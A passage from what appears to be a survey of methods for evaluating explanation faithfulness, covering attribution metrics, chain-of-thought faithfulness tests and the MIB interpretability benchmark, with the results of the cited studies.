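A is better than B on infidelity but worse on sufficiency. C is better than B on comprehensiveness, because its top word is "never", but worse on infidelity, because its numbers are much too large.

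### The choices inside a metric

Shanklin, Němeček and Biega (2026), in *Navigating Disagreement Among Criteria for Evaluating Explanation Faithfulness*, call two metrics rank-non-equivalent if they rank some pair of explanations in opposite orders for some model and input. They used an invented model with four on/off inputs to prove that every pair of metrics among sufficiency, comprehensiveness and infidelity is rank-non-equivalent. Switching an input on never lowers this model's score, so the reversals don't depend on words like "never" that flip the meaning of their neighbours. One of the three attributions they compared exactly matched the effect of deleting each input on its own. It had a perfect infidelity of zero but came last on the other two metrics, because the effects of single deletions don't determine the effect of deleting two inputs together.

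To locate the source of such conflicts, Shanklin and colleagues write metrics in a common form, which they call the faithfulness functional:

$$\text{Faith}(e; x, s) = \mathcal{A}_{\omega \sim \nu}\bigl[\ell(\omega; s)\bigr].$$

For an explanation $e$, the distribution $\nu$ determines which altered inputs to compare with the original. The rule $\ell$ assesses each comparison by how far the model's response favours the explanation, and $\mathcal{A}$ aggregates the assessments into one number. The researchers rewrote eight existing metrics this way without changing how any of them ranks explanations. The metrics fall into three groups:

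| What the metric tests | Metric | Altered inputs | Favourable result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attributions match changes in the output | Infidelity | Random changes | The predicted change is close to the actual one |
| | Faithfulness correlation | Random sets of features replaced | Predicted and actual changes rise and fall together |
| The output depends on the chosen features | Comprehensiveness | Rationale deleted | The score falls |
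| | Area over the perturbation curve | Top features altered, for several set sizes | The score falls |
| | Prediction gap on important features | Top features altered, for several set sizes | The score moves in either direction |
| The chosen features are enough | Sufficiency | Everything except the rationale deleted | The score stays high |
| | Insertion | Top features restored, for several set sizes | The score is high |
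| | Prediction gap on unimportant features | All but the top features altered, for several set sizes | The score stays the same |

Changing any one of the three choices can change the result. Comprehensiveness and the area over the perturbation curve assess a comparison in the same way, but comprehensiveness tests a single rationale, while the area also depends on whether an attribution ranks the features correctly. The prediction gap on important features instead measures the absolute size of the change. Deleting "slow" from the review "excellent but slow" probably raises the positive score, which counts against "slow" as a rationale under comprehensiveness but in its favour under the prediction gap.

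Aggregation matters too. Seven of the metrics take an average, but faithfulness correlation takes a correlation, which ignores the scale of the numbers. In the "never boring" example, it would give attributions A and C the same perfect score, although C had the worst infidelity of the three. (With only two comparisons, a correlation can only be 1 or −1.)

### What an explanation claims

Shanklin and colleagues consider three reasons a field might have many conflicting metrics for one property. Researchers might disagree about what the property is. They might agree on the general idea but make it precise in different ways. Or they might be trying to measure exactly the same quantity but making different errors.

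One view is that faithfulness metrics conflict mostly because they make the same idea precise in different ways. The shared idea is that a faithful explanation is accurate, but accuracy can only be tested against a definite claim, and a highlighted word doesn't make one. Suppose the word "excellent" is enough to support a model's prediction, but the prediction would stay the same without it. Highlighting "excellent" is then accurate if it means that the word is enough, and inaccurate if it means that the prediction depends on the word. Attribution scores are also ambiguous, since they could be read as forecasts of how much the model's score will change, as a ranking of the words, or as a way to pick the top few. On this view, evaluators should decide what the explanation is for and choose the metric that tests the corresponding claim, as Shanklin and colleagues try to do for the notices that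 American lenders send to rejected applicants.

This argument is convincing for the disagreement between sufficiency and comprehensiveness, because the scores in the "never boring" example are exact and there is no error to remove. Shanklin and colleagues' case against rival ideas of faithfulness is weaker, because they include only metrics based on the model's output scores. As they acknowledge, someone might instead call an explanation faithful if the network's internal computation runs through it. Tests of that claim, such as activation patching, fall outside their framework, so the apparent agreement on what faithfulness means results partly from their choice of metrics.

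### When the best method changes with the criterion

The choice of criterion has large practical effects. Mersha, Yigezu and colleagues (2025), in *A Unified Framework with Novel Metrics for Evaluating the Effectiveness of XAI*, compared five attribution methods on five text classifiers and two datasets. The classifiers ranged from TinyBERT, with 14.5 million weights, to DeBERTa-xlarge. These were the results for DeBERTa-xlarge on film reviews:

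| Method | Human agreement (high is better) | Robustness (low is better) | Consistency (high is better) | Contrastivity (high is better) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LIME | **0.969** | 0.009 | 0.990 | 0.577 |
| SHAP | 0.663 | 0.214 | 0.978 | 0.545 |
| Integrated gradients | 0.372 | 0.441 | 0.963 | 0.390 |
| Layer-wise relevance propagation | 0.198 | 0.912 | 0.989 | **0.937** |
| Attention | 0.065 | **0.007** | **1.000** | 0.038 |

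Layer-wise relevance propagation passes credit for the output back through the network one layer at a time. Of the five methods, it was the best at giving different explanations for different classes (contrastivity) but the least stable under small changes to the text (robustness). Attention was the most stable but matched human judgments least.

None of these criteria directly measures faithfulness. Human agreement compares the top-ranked words with the choices of three machine-learning experts, so it measures plausibility. Explanations count as robust when they barely change, so a method that gave every word the same score on every text would be perfectly robust. Consistency measures whether differences in the explanations track differences in attention between copies of the same classifier trained with different random seeds. When attention is the explanation, this criterion compares attention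 with itself, which is why attention scores almost perfectly.

Mersha and colleagues also average the four criteria with equal weights, and LIME comes first. But the choice of equal weights needs to be justified, and some of the published averages don't match the published scores. For integrated gradients in the table above, the formula gives about 0.57, while the paper reports 0.74.

### Inputs unlike the training data

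Even evaluators who agree on the claim can get conflicting results, because deleting words often produces text unlike the model's training data. If the score then falls, the deleted words may have mattered, or the unfamiliar text may have caused the drop.

Hooker, Erhan and colleagues (2018), in *A Benchmark for Interpretability Methods in Deep Neural Networks*, showed how large this effect can be in image recognition. Their network classified 76.68 percent of ordinary images correctly. When they replaced a random 90 percent of each image's pixels with a constant value, the network's accuracy fell to 0.5 percent. A new network trained on images altered in the same way reached 63.53 percent. The remaining pixels therefore held most of the information a network needs, and most of the original fall occurred because the altered images were unlike those the first network was trained on.

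*Counterfactuals As a Means for Evaluating Faithfulness of Attribution Methods* (2024) found the same problem in a language model, an instruction-tuned version of Google's Gemma. Erasing the important words, replacing them with a neutral token or hiding them from the attention mechanism often produced inputs outside the model's normal range. When a second model wrote natural replacements, the inputs stayed within that range. *The Out-of-Distribution Problem in Explainability and Search Methods for Feature Importance Explanations* (2021) had already argued for evaluating explanations on inputs that resemble the training data. But natural replacements add their own meaning, so the result depends partly on which words the second model chooses.

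Basu and Chakraborty (2026), in *ICE*, measured how much the method of removal matters. They tested attention and gradient attributions on seven language models, with 1.5 to 8 billion weights, and four classification tasks. For each text, they kept the top-ranked 20 percent of the tokens and either deleted the others or replaced them with tokens from other texts. They measured how much of the prediction survived as

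$$\frac{s(\text{altered input}) - s(\text{empty input})}{s(\text{original input}) - s(\text{empty input})}.$$

In one illustration, a model gives "a gorgeous, witty, seductive movie" a positive score of 0.78 and an empty input 0.50. When every word except "gorgeous" and "seductive" is deleted, the score is 0.72, which keeps 79 percent of the full phrase's gain over the empty input. When unrelated words replace the deleted ones, the score is 0.61, which keeps only 39 percent.

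The researchers then repeated the test with 50 random sets of tokens, each the same size as the real rationale. The win rate is the share of these sets that the rationale beat, so 50 percent is no better than chance. On a task of judging how one sentence relates to another, attention had a win rate of 86.4 percent for Llama-3.2 when the researchers deleted the other tokens, but 42.6 percent when they replaced them. Gradients scored about 84 percent with deletion and 83 percent with replacement. An evaluator would therefore have slightly preferred attention to gradients after using deletion, but rejected it as worse than random after using replacement.

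Gaps this large were rare. Switching between deletion and replacement moved attention's win rate across the researchers' 55 percent threshold for positive evidence in 5 of 28 cases. Deletion tended to give higher win rates on short texts, and replacement on long reviews. For Qwen 2.5 on the same sentence task, the two methods gave win rates of 77.3 and 77.5 percent, and their agreement is much better evidence than either figure alone.

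The comparison with random tokens matters as much as the method of removal. In 18 of 56 tests with deletion, the attribution did worse than chance, often because gradients gave the most weight to words such as "a" at the start of a sentence. An ordinary comprehensiveness score can still be high in such cases, because deleting almost anything damages the output. When Basu and Chakraborty applied the comparison to steps of written reasoning, one selection of steps from a 70-billion-parameter Llama model scored 0.95 on comprehensiveness but beat only 19 percent of random selections. Their win rates against random selections also barely correlated with how well an attribution matched the words that people had marked, so agreement with people is a poor substitute for this test.

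### Retraining the model

The comparison between the two image networks suggests a remedy, which Hooker and colleagues named ROAR, for "remove and retrain":

1. Use an attribution method to rank the pixels in every training and test image.
2. Replace the top-ranked pixels with an average colour.
3. Train a new network from scratch on the altered training images.
4. Measure its accuracy on the altered test images. A larger fall counts in favour of the attribution method.

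"A Benchmark for Interpretability Methods in Deep Neural Networks" tested ROAR, which removes the features ranked most important and retrains the model before measuring accuracy. The test used artificial data with 16 features, only 4 of them informative. Without retraining, accuracy fell quickly even when the ranking put the useless features first, so a bad ranking looked good. When the model was retrained, accuracy held until informative features were removed. On real images, several popular methods, including integrated gradients, did no better than random rankings under ROAR.

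Retraining has a serious drawback because the evaluator tests a different model from the one that produced the explanation. If we deleted "excellent" from every training review, a new model could learn to rely on phrases like "never boring" and remain accurate. ROAR would then suggest that "excellent" was unimportant, even if the original model had relied on it heavily. *Faithfulness Measurable Masked Language Models* (Madsen, Reddy and Chandar, 2023) adds that the procedure can leak the correct labels into the altered data. Retraining also takes a lot of computing. Hooker and colleagues generated 540 altered datasets for 18 attribution methods and trained five networks for each condition. Doing the same with a frontier language model would be far too expensive.

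ROAR scores can also improve for reasons unrelated to the model. In *On Pitfalls of RemOve-And-Retrain*, Song, Cha and Seo (2023) blurred attribution maps before running the test. Blurring a map cannot add information about the network, but it improved the ROAR result in 76 of 81 comparisons. This is probably because a blurred map removes whole patches of an image, while a sharp one removes scattered pixels that the retrained network can infer from neighbouring pixels. On a dataset of bird photographs, removing a random half of the pixels left accuracy at 71 percent, but removing one random rectangle of the same area cut it to 28 percent. Song and colleagues tested only images, so the bias may be weaker or stronger for text.

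Madsen and colleagues avoid repeated retraining by hiding words during the last stage of training. In half of the examples, they hide a random share of the words, from none to all. The model learns to handle missing words, so evaluators can hide any of them without retraining it, and a statistical test checks whether the altered inputs are still in-distribution for the model. This worked on 16 classification datasets, and attribution methods that themselves hide words became consistently more faithful. It doesn't help evaluators whose model was trained in the ordinary way.

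*Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models* (2026) builds a similar requirement into its definition of faithfulness. An attribution is faithful only if it predicts the effects of a stated set of input changes to within a stated tolerance, and if training has prepared the model for those changes. This is stricter than most definitions, and many existing evaluations of language models would probably fail the training condition.

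### Soft perturbation

A cheaper remedy is to damage words instead of deleting them. Zhao and Aletras (2023), in *Incorporating Attribution Importance for Improving Faithfulness Metrics*, randomly set some of the numbers that represent each token to zero. If a token has an importance of $a_i$ between 0 and 1, the chance of keeping each number is

$$q_i = a_i \;\text{ for soft sufficiency}, \qquad q_i = 1 - a_i \;\text{ for soft comprehensiveness}.$$

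So an important token stays mostly intact in the sufficiency test and loses most of its numbers in the comprehensiveness test. Both tests use the whole attribution, so evaluators don't have to decide how many top words to keep.

The soft versions were better at telling real attributions from random ones, a property called diagnosticity, but only soft comprehensiveness succeeded more than half the time. The soft versions also ranked the attribution methods differently. DeepLIFT came first of five by soft comprehensiveness and fourth by the original version.

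Soft perturbation brought in a new error of its own. *Faithfulness Evaluation for Decoder-only LLM Attributions with Controlled Retained Information* points out that a method with higher scores overall keeps more of the input, and can do well on soft sufficiency for that reason alone. On film reviews with a Llama model, random scores kept about 80 words on average and integrated gradients about 18. The random scores got 0.132 on soft sufficiency, where higher is better in this version, and beat all six established methods in the comparison. The paper's correction raises every importance score to a power $\alpha$, chosen separately for each attribution so that

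$$\frac{1}{m}\sum_{i=1}^{m} a_i^{\alpha} = \pi,$$

where $m$ is the number of tokens and $\pi$ is the same for all methods. Every method then keeps the same expected amount of text. With this correction, random scores had the lowest average on soft sufficiency for both of the language models in the main comparison.

### How much disagreement better metrics could remove

Fixing a real flaw in the metrics did not make them agree. The paper's own attribution method came first of nine on soft comprehensiveness for both models, but only seventh on soft sufficiency. We would expect this disagreement if the metrics test different claims. Some measurement error probably remains too, because random scores still beat at least two established methods on soft comprehensiveness for each model.

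Other evidence points more clearly to error. Sarpong and Commey describe work by Tomsett and colleagues in which one metric often ranked lowest the method that another ranked highest, and some metrics depended strongly on settings their inventors had not documented. Basu and Chakraborty found that rewording the prompt could also reverse which method scored higher. With one prompt for classifying film reviews, GPT-2's attention had a win rate of 72.7 percent and its gradients 62.0 percent. With a shorter prompt, attention fell to 43.4 percent and gradients to 55.2 percent.

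Evaluators can separate the two causes by holding the claim fixed and varying the procedure. Someone who says that a few words are enough to support a prediction rarely means that this holds only when the other words are deleted rather than replaced. If the choice between deletion and replacement changes the result, as it did for Llama-3.2, the evaluator should treat the result as uncertain. Shanklin and colleagues allow that such choices may sometimes be errors and sometimes part of the claim, depending on the setting. Their proof requires only one model in which two metrics conflict, so it doesn't establish how often real language models produce conflicts that no better procedure could remove.

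Sarpong and Commey recommend reporting several metrics and where they disagree, and Basu and Chakraborty recommend using at least two removal methods and a random baseline. Both recommendations are sensible, but an evaluator still has to decide which claim matters. Someone who wants to know whether the review would have received a lower score without "never" needs the comprehensiveness result. A better sufficiency score for "excellent" is no reason to doubt that result.

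## Do the tests of written explanations work when the right answer is known?

Sufficiency and comprehensiveness are measured by deleting words from the input, so they don't apply directly to a chain of thought or a self-explanation, which the model writes itself. Evaluators alter the written reasoning, the question or the model's knowledge, and check whether the answer changes as it should if the explanation is faithful. These tests often disagree about the same explanation, so researchers have started trying the tests on cases where they already know which explanation is faithful.

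### What each test counts as unfaithful

| Test | What the evaluator does | Result that counts as unfaithful |
|---|---|---|
| Counterfactual edit | Inserts a word into the question | The answer changes, but the explanation leaves out the word |
| Early answering | Cuts the reasoning short and asks for an answer | The answer stays the same |
| Adding mistakes | Puts an error into the reasoning | The answer stays the same |
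| Filler tokens | Replaces the reasoning with dots | The answer stays the same |
| Paraphrasing | Rewords the reasoning | The answer changes |
| CC-SHAP | Compares the input words that mattered for the answer with those that mattered for the explanation | The two sets of scores differ |
| Unlearning a step | Makes the model forget what one step of the reasoning contains | The answer stays the same whichever step the model forgets |

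In 2023, Lanham and colleagues proposed the four tests that alter the reasoning. Paraphrasing is the only one that keeps the meaning, so the answer should not change. If it does, the exact wording may carry information that a human reader cannot see.

An explanation can fail these tests and still be true. On an easy question, a model may reach the same answer with or without its written reasoning. The reasoning would then count as unfaithful under early answering, even if it gives the model's actual reasons. Counterfactual edits, like hint tests, provide evidence only when the insertion changes the answer, and the usual version inserts a random adjective or adverb, which rarely changes it.

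CC-SHAP, which Parcalabescu and Frank introduced in 2023, computes Shapley values for every input word twice, once for the answer and once for the explanation. The two sets of values can match even when the explanation is false. For example, a model might write that Dallas is in Oklahoma, and that explanation would depend on the word "Dallas" just as the answer does.

A model can still use the knowledge behind a reasoning step after the step is deleted from the text. Tutek, Hashemi Chaleshtori and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring Chain of Thought Faithfulness by Unlearning Reasoning Steps*, therefore change the model's weights to make it forget one step at a time. If $y$ is the original answer and $y^{(i)}$ is the answer after the model forgets step $i$, the chain counts as faithful when $y^{(i)} \neq y$ for at least one step. This rule favours long chains. If forgetting any step had a 5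 percent chance of changing the answer by accident, a chain of ten steps would pass $1 - 0.95^{10}$, or about 40 percent, of the time. Such accidents seem to be a real problem. Sun (2026), in *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations*, cites work by Mitsuhashi and colleagues in which unlearning irrelevant or shuffled text also changed the scores substantially.

### Diagnosticity

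Chan, Kong and Liang (2022), in *A Comparative Study of Faithfulness Metrics for Model Interpretability Methods*, faced a similar conflict among metrics for feature attributions. For one film review, LIME's attribution came first of four on one metric and last on another. To decide which metrics to trust, they defined the diagnosticity of a metric $F$ as the probability that it ranks a pair of explanations correctly:

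$$D(F) = P\bigl(F(u) > F(v) \mid u \text{ is more faithful than } v\bigr).$$

Measuring diagnosticity requires pairs of explanations whose correct ranking we already know. Chan and colleagues used random importance scores as the less faithful explanation in each pair, and scores from LIME, gradients and similar methods as the more faithful one. They proved that if each presumed ranking is correct with probability above $1 - \varepsilon$, the estimate of diagnosticity is off by less than $\varepsilon$. Sufficiency and comprehensiveness were among the best of the six metrics they tested.

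It isn't clear that $\varepsilon$ is small for language models, since Basu and Chakraborty found that real attributions sometimes did worse than random ones. Random scores also don't help with written explanations, because a metric could reject random text for making no sense and still fail to detect a fluent but false explanation.

### Same answer, different reasons

In *A Causal Lens for Evaluating Faithfulness Metrics*, Zaman and Srivastava (2025) created pairs of explanations that both make sense, though only one is faithful. Suppose we edit one copy of a model so that Berlin is the capital of France, and another so that London is. Asked whether Paris is the capital of France, both copies should answer "no". For the first copy, "because Berlin is the capital of France" is a faithful explanation and "because London is the capital of France" is an unfaithful one. The researchers give both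 explanations to the same copy and check whether a metric scores the faithful one higher. They call the metric's success rate its causal diagnosticity.

They built four tasks on this principle:

- **Fact-checking.** The question is whether Rihanna is a singer. In one copy she is a researcher and in the other a lawyer, so both should answer "no".
- **Analogies.** The model completes "Athens is to Greece like Paris is to". One copy can use the fact that both cities are capitals. In the other, France has a different capital, so only the fact that Paris is a French city supports the answer.
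- **Counting.** Of a countertop, a grape and a kiwifruit, two are fruits. In the edited copy the countertop is a fruit and the grape is furniture, which still makes two.
- **Multi-step reasoning.** The question is whether more people today are related to Genghis Khan than to Julius Caesar, who had three children. The edits give Genghis Khan seven or eleven children instead of sixteen, and the answer is still "yes".

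In the main experiments, the researchers made the edits by stating the new facts in the prompt. They also prepared the explanations themselves instead of asking the edited models for them, so that each explanation reflected the right edit. These were the results for Qwen-2.5-7B and Gemma-2-9B, in that order:

| Metric | Fact-checking | Analogies | Counting | Multi-step |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Early answering | 0.752 / 0.416 | 0.501 / 0.300 | 0.468 / 0.286 | 0.490 / 0.465 |
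| Filler tokens | 0.824 / 0.280 | 0.554 / 0.551 | 0.432 / 0.266 | 0.515 / 0.470 |
| Adding mistakes | 0.493 / 0.405 | 0.580 / 0.599 | 0.579 / 0.417 | 0.440 / 0.550 |
| Paraphrasing | 0.561 / 0.563 | 0.561 / 0.509 | 0.609 / 0.581 | 0.510 / 0.535 |
| CC-SHAP, chain of thought | 0.559 / 0.598 | 0.318 / 0.939 | 0.539 / 0.506 | 0.490 / 0.540 |
| CC-SHAP, explanation after the answer | 0.554 / 0.540 | 0.345 / 0.898 | 0.551 / 0.466 | 0.475 / 0.560 |
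| Simulatability | 0.013 / 0.077 | 0.008 / 0.007 | 0.011 / 0.011 | 0.005 / 0.020 |
| Counterfactual edits | 0.000 / 0.000 | 0.000 / 0.000 | 0.000 / 0.000 | 0.000 / 0.000 |

(Simulatability measures whether an explanation helps someone, here a smaller language model, to predict the answer.)

Picking one explanation from each pair at random would score 0.50. No metric scored significantly higher than that on every task and model. Paraphrasing came closest, with all eight of its scores above 0.50 and five significantly so, but its highest was only 0.609. On multi-step reasoning, no metric did significantly better than guessing, although that task had only 200 questions, so a modest advantage could have gone undetected.

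A metric can also work on one model and fail on another. In fact-checking, the filler tokens metric ranked 82 percent of pairs correctly with Qwen but 28 percent with Gemma. An evaluator who validated it on Qwen and then used it on Gemma would usually have preferred the wrong explanation. Zaman and Srivastava suggest that early answering varies between models partly because truncated text can be unlike anything in a model's training data.

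### Ties count as failures

The scores near zero look much worse than guessing because the formula for diagnosticity counts ties as failures. It requires the faithful explanation to score strictly higher than the other one in the pair. Ties are common because most of these tests, in their original form, only pass or fail an explanation.

A metric that tosses a fair coin for each explanation will rank a quarter of the pairs correctly, rank a quarter incorrectly and tie on half, for a diagnosticity of 0.25. If it instead passes each explanation with probability $p$, it scores $p(1-p)$, which is about 0.01 when $p$ is 0.01. So we would expect a score near zero from a metric that gives almost every explanation the same verdict. Such a score doesn't mean that the metric prefers unfaithful explanations.

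Zaman and Srivastava's comparison supports this reading. For the four tests that alter the reasoning, they also tried a continuous score, which measures how far the probability of the original answer moves. With Qwen, this raised diagnosticity in all 16 combinations of test and task. In fact-checking, for example, the filler-token test went from 0.008 to 0.824 with the same alteration to the text. They conclude that continuous metrics are more diagnostic, and a metric that always ties indeed can't help anyone choose between two explanations. But part of the gap arises because their scoring gives no credit for ties. If each tie counted as half a success, a metric that always tied would score 0.50, the same as guessing. The published scores don't separate ties from wrong rankings, so we can't tell how the yes-or-no metrics would do under that rule.

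### Edits that did not take hold

The approach depends on the edits working. If a model still treats Paris as the capital of France after an edit, the explanation the researchers labelled unfaithful may be the faithful one, and a good metric would then score below 0.50.

Zaman and Srivastava checked whether the explanation that matched each model's edit was more predictable to that model than the other explanation. It nearly always was in fact-checking, and somewhat less often in multi-step reasoning and counting. In the analogies task, it was more predictable for fewer than half of the pairs, probably because the edits contradicted very widely known facts. We can therefore learn little about the metrics from the analogy scores, including CC-SHAP's high score of 0.939.

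This check is lenient even where the edits passed. The new fact was in the prompt, so a sentence repeating it would be easy to predict whether or not the model used the fact to answer. Fact-checking provides better evidence because the edit changes the correct answer from "yes" to "no", so a model that ignored the edit would probably answer wrongly. In the other three tasks, the edit doesn't change the correct answer, so a model could ignore it and still be right.

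The researchers also repeated three tasks with MEMIT, which edits facts by changing the model's weights. They report that the results agreed closely with those from prompt edits, with a correlation of 0.91 across the metrics in fact-checking. This agreement comes from the two yes-or-no metrics, which scored close to zero both times. Among the other six scores, the correlation is about −0.4. The filler tokens score fell from 0.824 with prompt edits to 0.459 with MEMIT, and the early answering score fell from 0.752 to 0.484. The best results in fact-checking may therefore have depended on having the new fact in the prompt.

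Results did not consistently improve with larger models. Among versions of Qwen-2.5 with 7, 32 and 72 billion weights, the score for paraphrasing improved from 0.741 to 0.936 in counting but fell from 0.711 to 0.396 in analogies.

### Other sources of ground truth

In *FaithCoT-Bench*, Shen and colleagues (2026) had experts label chains of thought from four models and mark the steps that showed unfaithfulness. They then compared eleven detection methods and found that unfaithfulness was harder to detect on questions that require a lot of knowledge and in more advanced models. The experts' labels are useful for finding reasoning that contradicts itself or doesn't lead to the stated answer. But the experts could not see what the network computed, so Jacovi and Goldberg's objection to human judgement still applies.

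Gur-Arieh, Marasović and Geva (2026), in *Faithfulness Metrics Don't Measure Faithfulness*, instead designed tasks in which the output reveals which intermediate computations must have produced it. In a hypothetical puzzle of this kind, a model could use either of two routes, with the numbers chosen so that one gives 41 and the other 43. If the model answers 43 but describes the route to 41, researchers can tell that its explanation is false without editing the model or looking inside it. Their benchmark, BonaFide, has 3,066 labelled chains of thought from 13 tasks and 10 models.

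Most of the metrics tested performed close to chance. Performance was measured by AUROC, the probability that a randomly chosen faithful chain scores higher than a randomly chosen unfaithful one, with ties counted as half. This avoids the tie problem in causal diagnosticity. The best metric for whole chains reached 0.70, and a different one was best for individual steps, at 0.59. Neither worked well in the other setting, and both required too much computation to be practical. Metrics also did worse on longer chains, which is discouraging because current reasoning models write very long ones.

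BonaFide is probably the strongest evidence so far, because its labels don't depend on whether an edit worked or on an expert's impression. However, the tasks have to be unusual for the output to reveal so much. Sun points out that what counts as ground truth in this research still depends on particular tasks and constructions. A metric that fails on BonaFide might do better on ordinary questions, but its users couldn't show that it did.

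### Training a model towards one metric

If several metrics measured the same property, training a model to score well on one should improve its scores on the rest. Sun, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Investigating the Interplay between Contextual and Parametric Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness under Optimization*, tested this with a framework called FaithMATE. They used three models with 4 to 8 billion weights, one dataset of science questions and one of logic questions. The six metrics were the four that alter the reasoning, CC-SHAP and unlearning. For each question they did the following:

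1. Sample several chains of thought from the model.
2. Score the chains with one metric and find the best and the worst.
3. Train the model to imitate the best chain, or to prefer it to the worst.
4. Score new chains from the trained model with every metric.

Among the four metrics that alter the reasoning, training towards one improved another in 45 of 72 cases on the science questions and 51 of 72 on the logic questions. Random changes would produce about 36 for each set. The metrics seem to have something in common, but improvement on one does not reliably predict improvement on the others. The average gains on other metrics were small, mostly between 0.01 and 0.02 on a scale from −1 to 1.

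The adding mistakes and paraphrasing tests conflicted most clearly. When Sun and colleagues trained Llama-3.1-8B towards adding mistakes on the science questions, its score on that test rose from 0.097 to 0.191. Its early answering score fell from 0.121 to 0.119, and its paraphrasing score moved from −0.022 to −0.038, further from the ideal of zero. Across all models and datasets, training towards adding mistakes made the paraphrasing score worse in 8 of 12 cases. This conflict is expected, because a model does well on the adding mistakes test by changing its answer when the reasoning is edited, and on the paraphrasing test by keeping it.

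Training towards the unlearning metric was more reliable, improving scores on other metrics in 24 of 30 cases on the science questions and 23 of 25 on the logic questions. Sun and colleagues recommend it as a training target. But Mitsuhashi and colleagues found that unlearning irrelevant text can also change the score, so some of the apparent faithfulness may be an artefact of the unlearning process.

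FaithMATE can't establish which metrics are right. Sun and colleagues acknowledge that no gold standard exists and that they measure only how far the metrics agree. Disagreements don't prove that the metrics measure different properties, because training can exploit a quirk of one metric without changing the property it was meant to measure. Agreement is just as hard to interpret, because the gains that several metrics shared came largely from chains that fitted their answers better, and a chain can fit its answer well without being the reason for it.

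### Newer tests and their controls

Several newer tests measure the effect of an intervention more finely. In *Mechanistic Evidence for Faithfulness Decay in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning*, Ye, Loffgren and colleagues corrupt individual steps and measure the drop in the model's confidence on a standardised scale, so the result doesn't depend on whether the answer changes. *Walk the Talk?*, by Matton and colleagues, compares the concepts in a question that an explanation implies were influential with those that influenced the answer. This is closer to what most readers want to know, because it tests the content of the explanation and not just whether the answer depends on the text. Many of the step-level tests are hard for outsiders to run because, according to *Measuring and curing reasoning rigidity* (2026), they need the model's weights, its token scores or many repeated runs.

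Jia, Benton and Easley (2026), in *Faithfulness as Information Flow*, measure how much of the information behind an answer passes through the chain of thought. One of their metrics, KL-Nec, compares the model's answer probabilities with and without access to the chain $C$, given the prompt $P$:

$$\text{KL-Nec} = D_{\mathrm{KL}}\bigl(p(A \mid P, C)\,\big\|\,p(A \mid P)\bigr).$$

Here $D_{\mathrm{KL}}$ measures how far apart two probability distributions are. A larger value should mean that the model depends more on its reasoning. The other metrics include the share of the answer's gradient that falls on the chain of thought rather than the prompt, and how uncertain a separate model is about the answer after reading the chain alone.

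To validate the metrics, researchers used a hint test with four language models as judges. Qwen3-8B acknowledged the hint's influence in 89.4 percent of cases and DeepSeek-R1-Distill-14B in 54.3 percent, so the researchers treated Qwen as the more faithful model. The gradient and uncertainty metrics gave the same order, but KL-Nec reversed it, and the difference was statistically significant.

This counts against using KL-Nec alone, but it only weakly supports the other metrics. With two models there is only one order to get right, and a metric unrelated to faithfulness would get it right half the time. The hint test used for comparison is also disputed, since Zaman and Srivastava argue that leaving out a hint doesn't prove a chain unfaithful. KL-Nec and the hint test may even measure different things. A model that states it is following a hint can read the answer straight from the prompt,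 so hiding its reasoning might change its answer very little. KL-Nec would then be low even though the chain accurately reported the hint.

In *From Concept Alignment to Causal Grounding*, Wang, Wang and colleagues (2026) have a model answer once directly and once after a chain of thought, and use a sparse autoencoder to find the features active at the answer in both runs. They then remove those features from the direct run and measure how far the probability of the answer falls.

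The drop was large, while removing the same number of random features active only in the direct run had almost no effect. The researchers could not have learned this from the overlap alone, because chains with above-average overlap were only about 8 percent more likely than chains in general to show an above-average drop. But the result depends on which layer they test. In Llama-3.1-8B, the drop could differ by as much as 0.3 between neighbouring layers, so two evaluators who chose different layers could reach different conclusions about the same chain. Some features that mattered to the answer also had no counterpart in the written reasoning. Wang and colleagues have no ground truth to check their metric against, so their evidence that it works comes from the control experiments.

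*What Would Falsify It?* (2026) illustrates why such controls have to be strict. It describes an experiment in which researchers fitted a direction in a model's activations to represent a cue in the prompt, then erased the direction to test a claim about how the model explains itself. In Llama-3.2-3B, erasing it had a substantial effect that remained under one kind of control. But when they fitted a new direction with the cue labels shuffled, so that it could not represent the cue, erasing that direction reproduced 61 to 76 percent of the original effect.

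## Can methods that look inside the network be ranked on a common benchmark?

Methods that analyse a network's internals are in one way easier to compare than written explanations. If a method identifies certain components as carrying out a task, anyone with the weights can disrupt the rest of the network and measure how much of the behaviour remains. But researchers used to choose their own tasks, models and formulas, so a new method could beat an old one because the test had changed. *MIB* (Mueller, Geiger and colleagues, 2025) fixed all three in the Mechanistic Interpretability Benchmark. The benchmark has public leaderboards and a private test set, and it is the best evidence that these methods can be ranked.

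MIB has two tracks, one for finding circuits and one for finding where a network represents a single concept. Both use four tasks:

- completing sentences such as "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave an apple to" with the right name
- adding or subtracting numbers of up to two digits
- answering multiple-choice questions about an object's colour, which the prompt states
- answering multiple-choice science questions for schoolchildren

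The models are GPT-2 Small, Qwen-2.5, Gemma-2 and Llama-3.1, in versions with 117 million to 8 billion weights, and a fifth, very small model that implements a known circuit for the names task. All five are far smaller than current frontier models. Every answer is a name, a number or a letter.

### Scoring a circuit at every size

Larger circuits usually reproduce more of a model's behaviour, so MIB scores each method's circuits at ten sizes, from 0.1 percent of the network's connections to all of them. For each size, evaluators replace the activations outside the circuit with activations from a second prompt that has a different answer. If $m$ is how strongly the model prefers the correct answer to the second prompt's answer, the faithfulness of a circuit $C$ is

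$$f(C) = \frac{m(C) - m(\varnothing)}{m(N) - m(\varnothing)},$$

where $N$ is the whole network and $\varnothing$ is the network with everything replaced. A circuit that recovers none of the preference gets 0, and one that matches the network gets 1. A circuit can also exceed 1 by leaving out components that work against the correct answer.

Mueller and colleagues noticed that researchers had been using faithfulness for two different purposes, so they split it into two scores. With $C_k$ for the circuit that contains a share $k$ of the connections,

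$$\text{CPR} = \int_0^1 f(C_k)\,dk, \qquad \text{CMD} = \int_0^1 \lvert 1 - f(C_k)\rvert\,dk.$$

A high CPR means the method finds components that help the model answer correctly. A low CMD means the circuits it finds behave like the whole network, weaknesses included. A method can do well on one score and badly on the other. If every circuit with up to half of the connections had a faithfulness of 2, CPR would be about 1.75, which is excellent, but CMD would be about 0.75, the same as if those circuits had recovered none of the network's performance.

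The best methods clearly beat random circuits on CMD:

| Method | Names, GPT-2 (CMD) | Names, Llama-3.1 (CMD) | Harder science questions, Llama-3.1 (CMD) | Known circuit (AUROC, high is better) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random circuits | 0.75 | 0.74 | 0.74 | 0.44 |
| Attribution patching, average activations | 0.29 | 0.04 | 0.20 | 0.78 |
| Attribution patching with integrated gradients, inputs | 0.03 | 0.01 | 0.22 | 0.71 |
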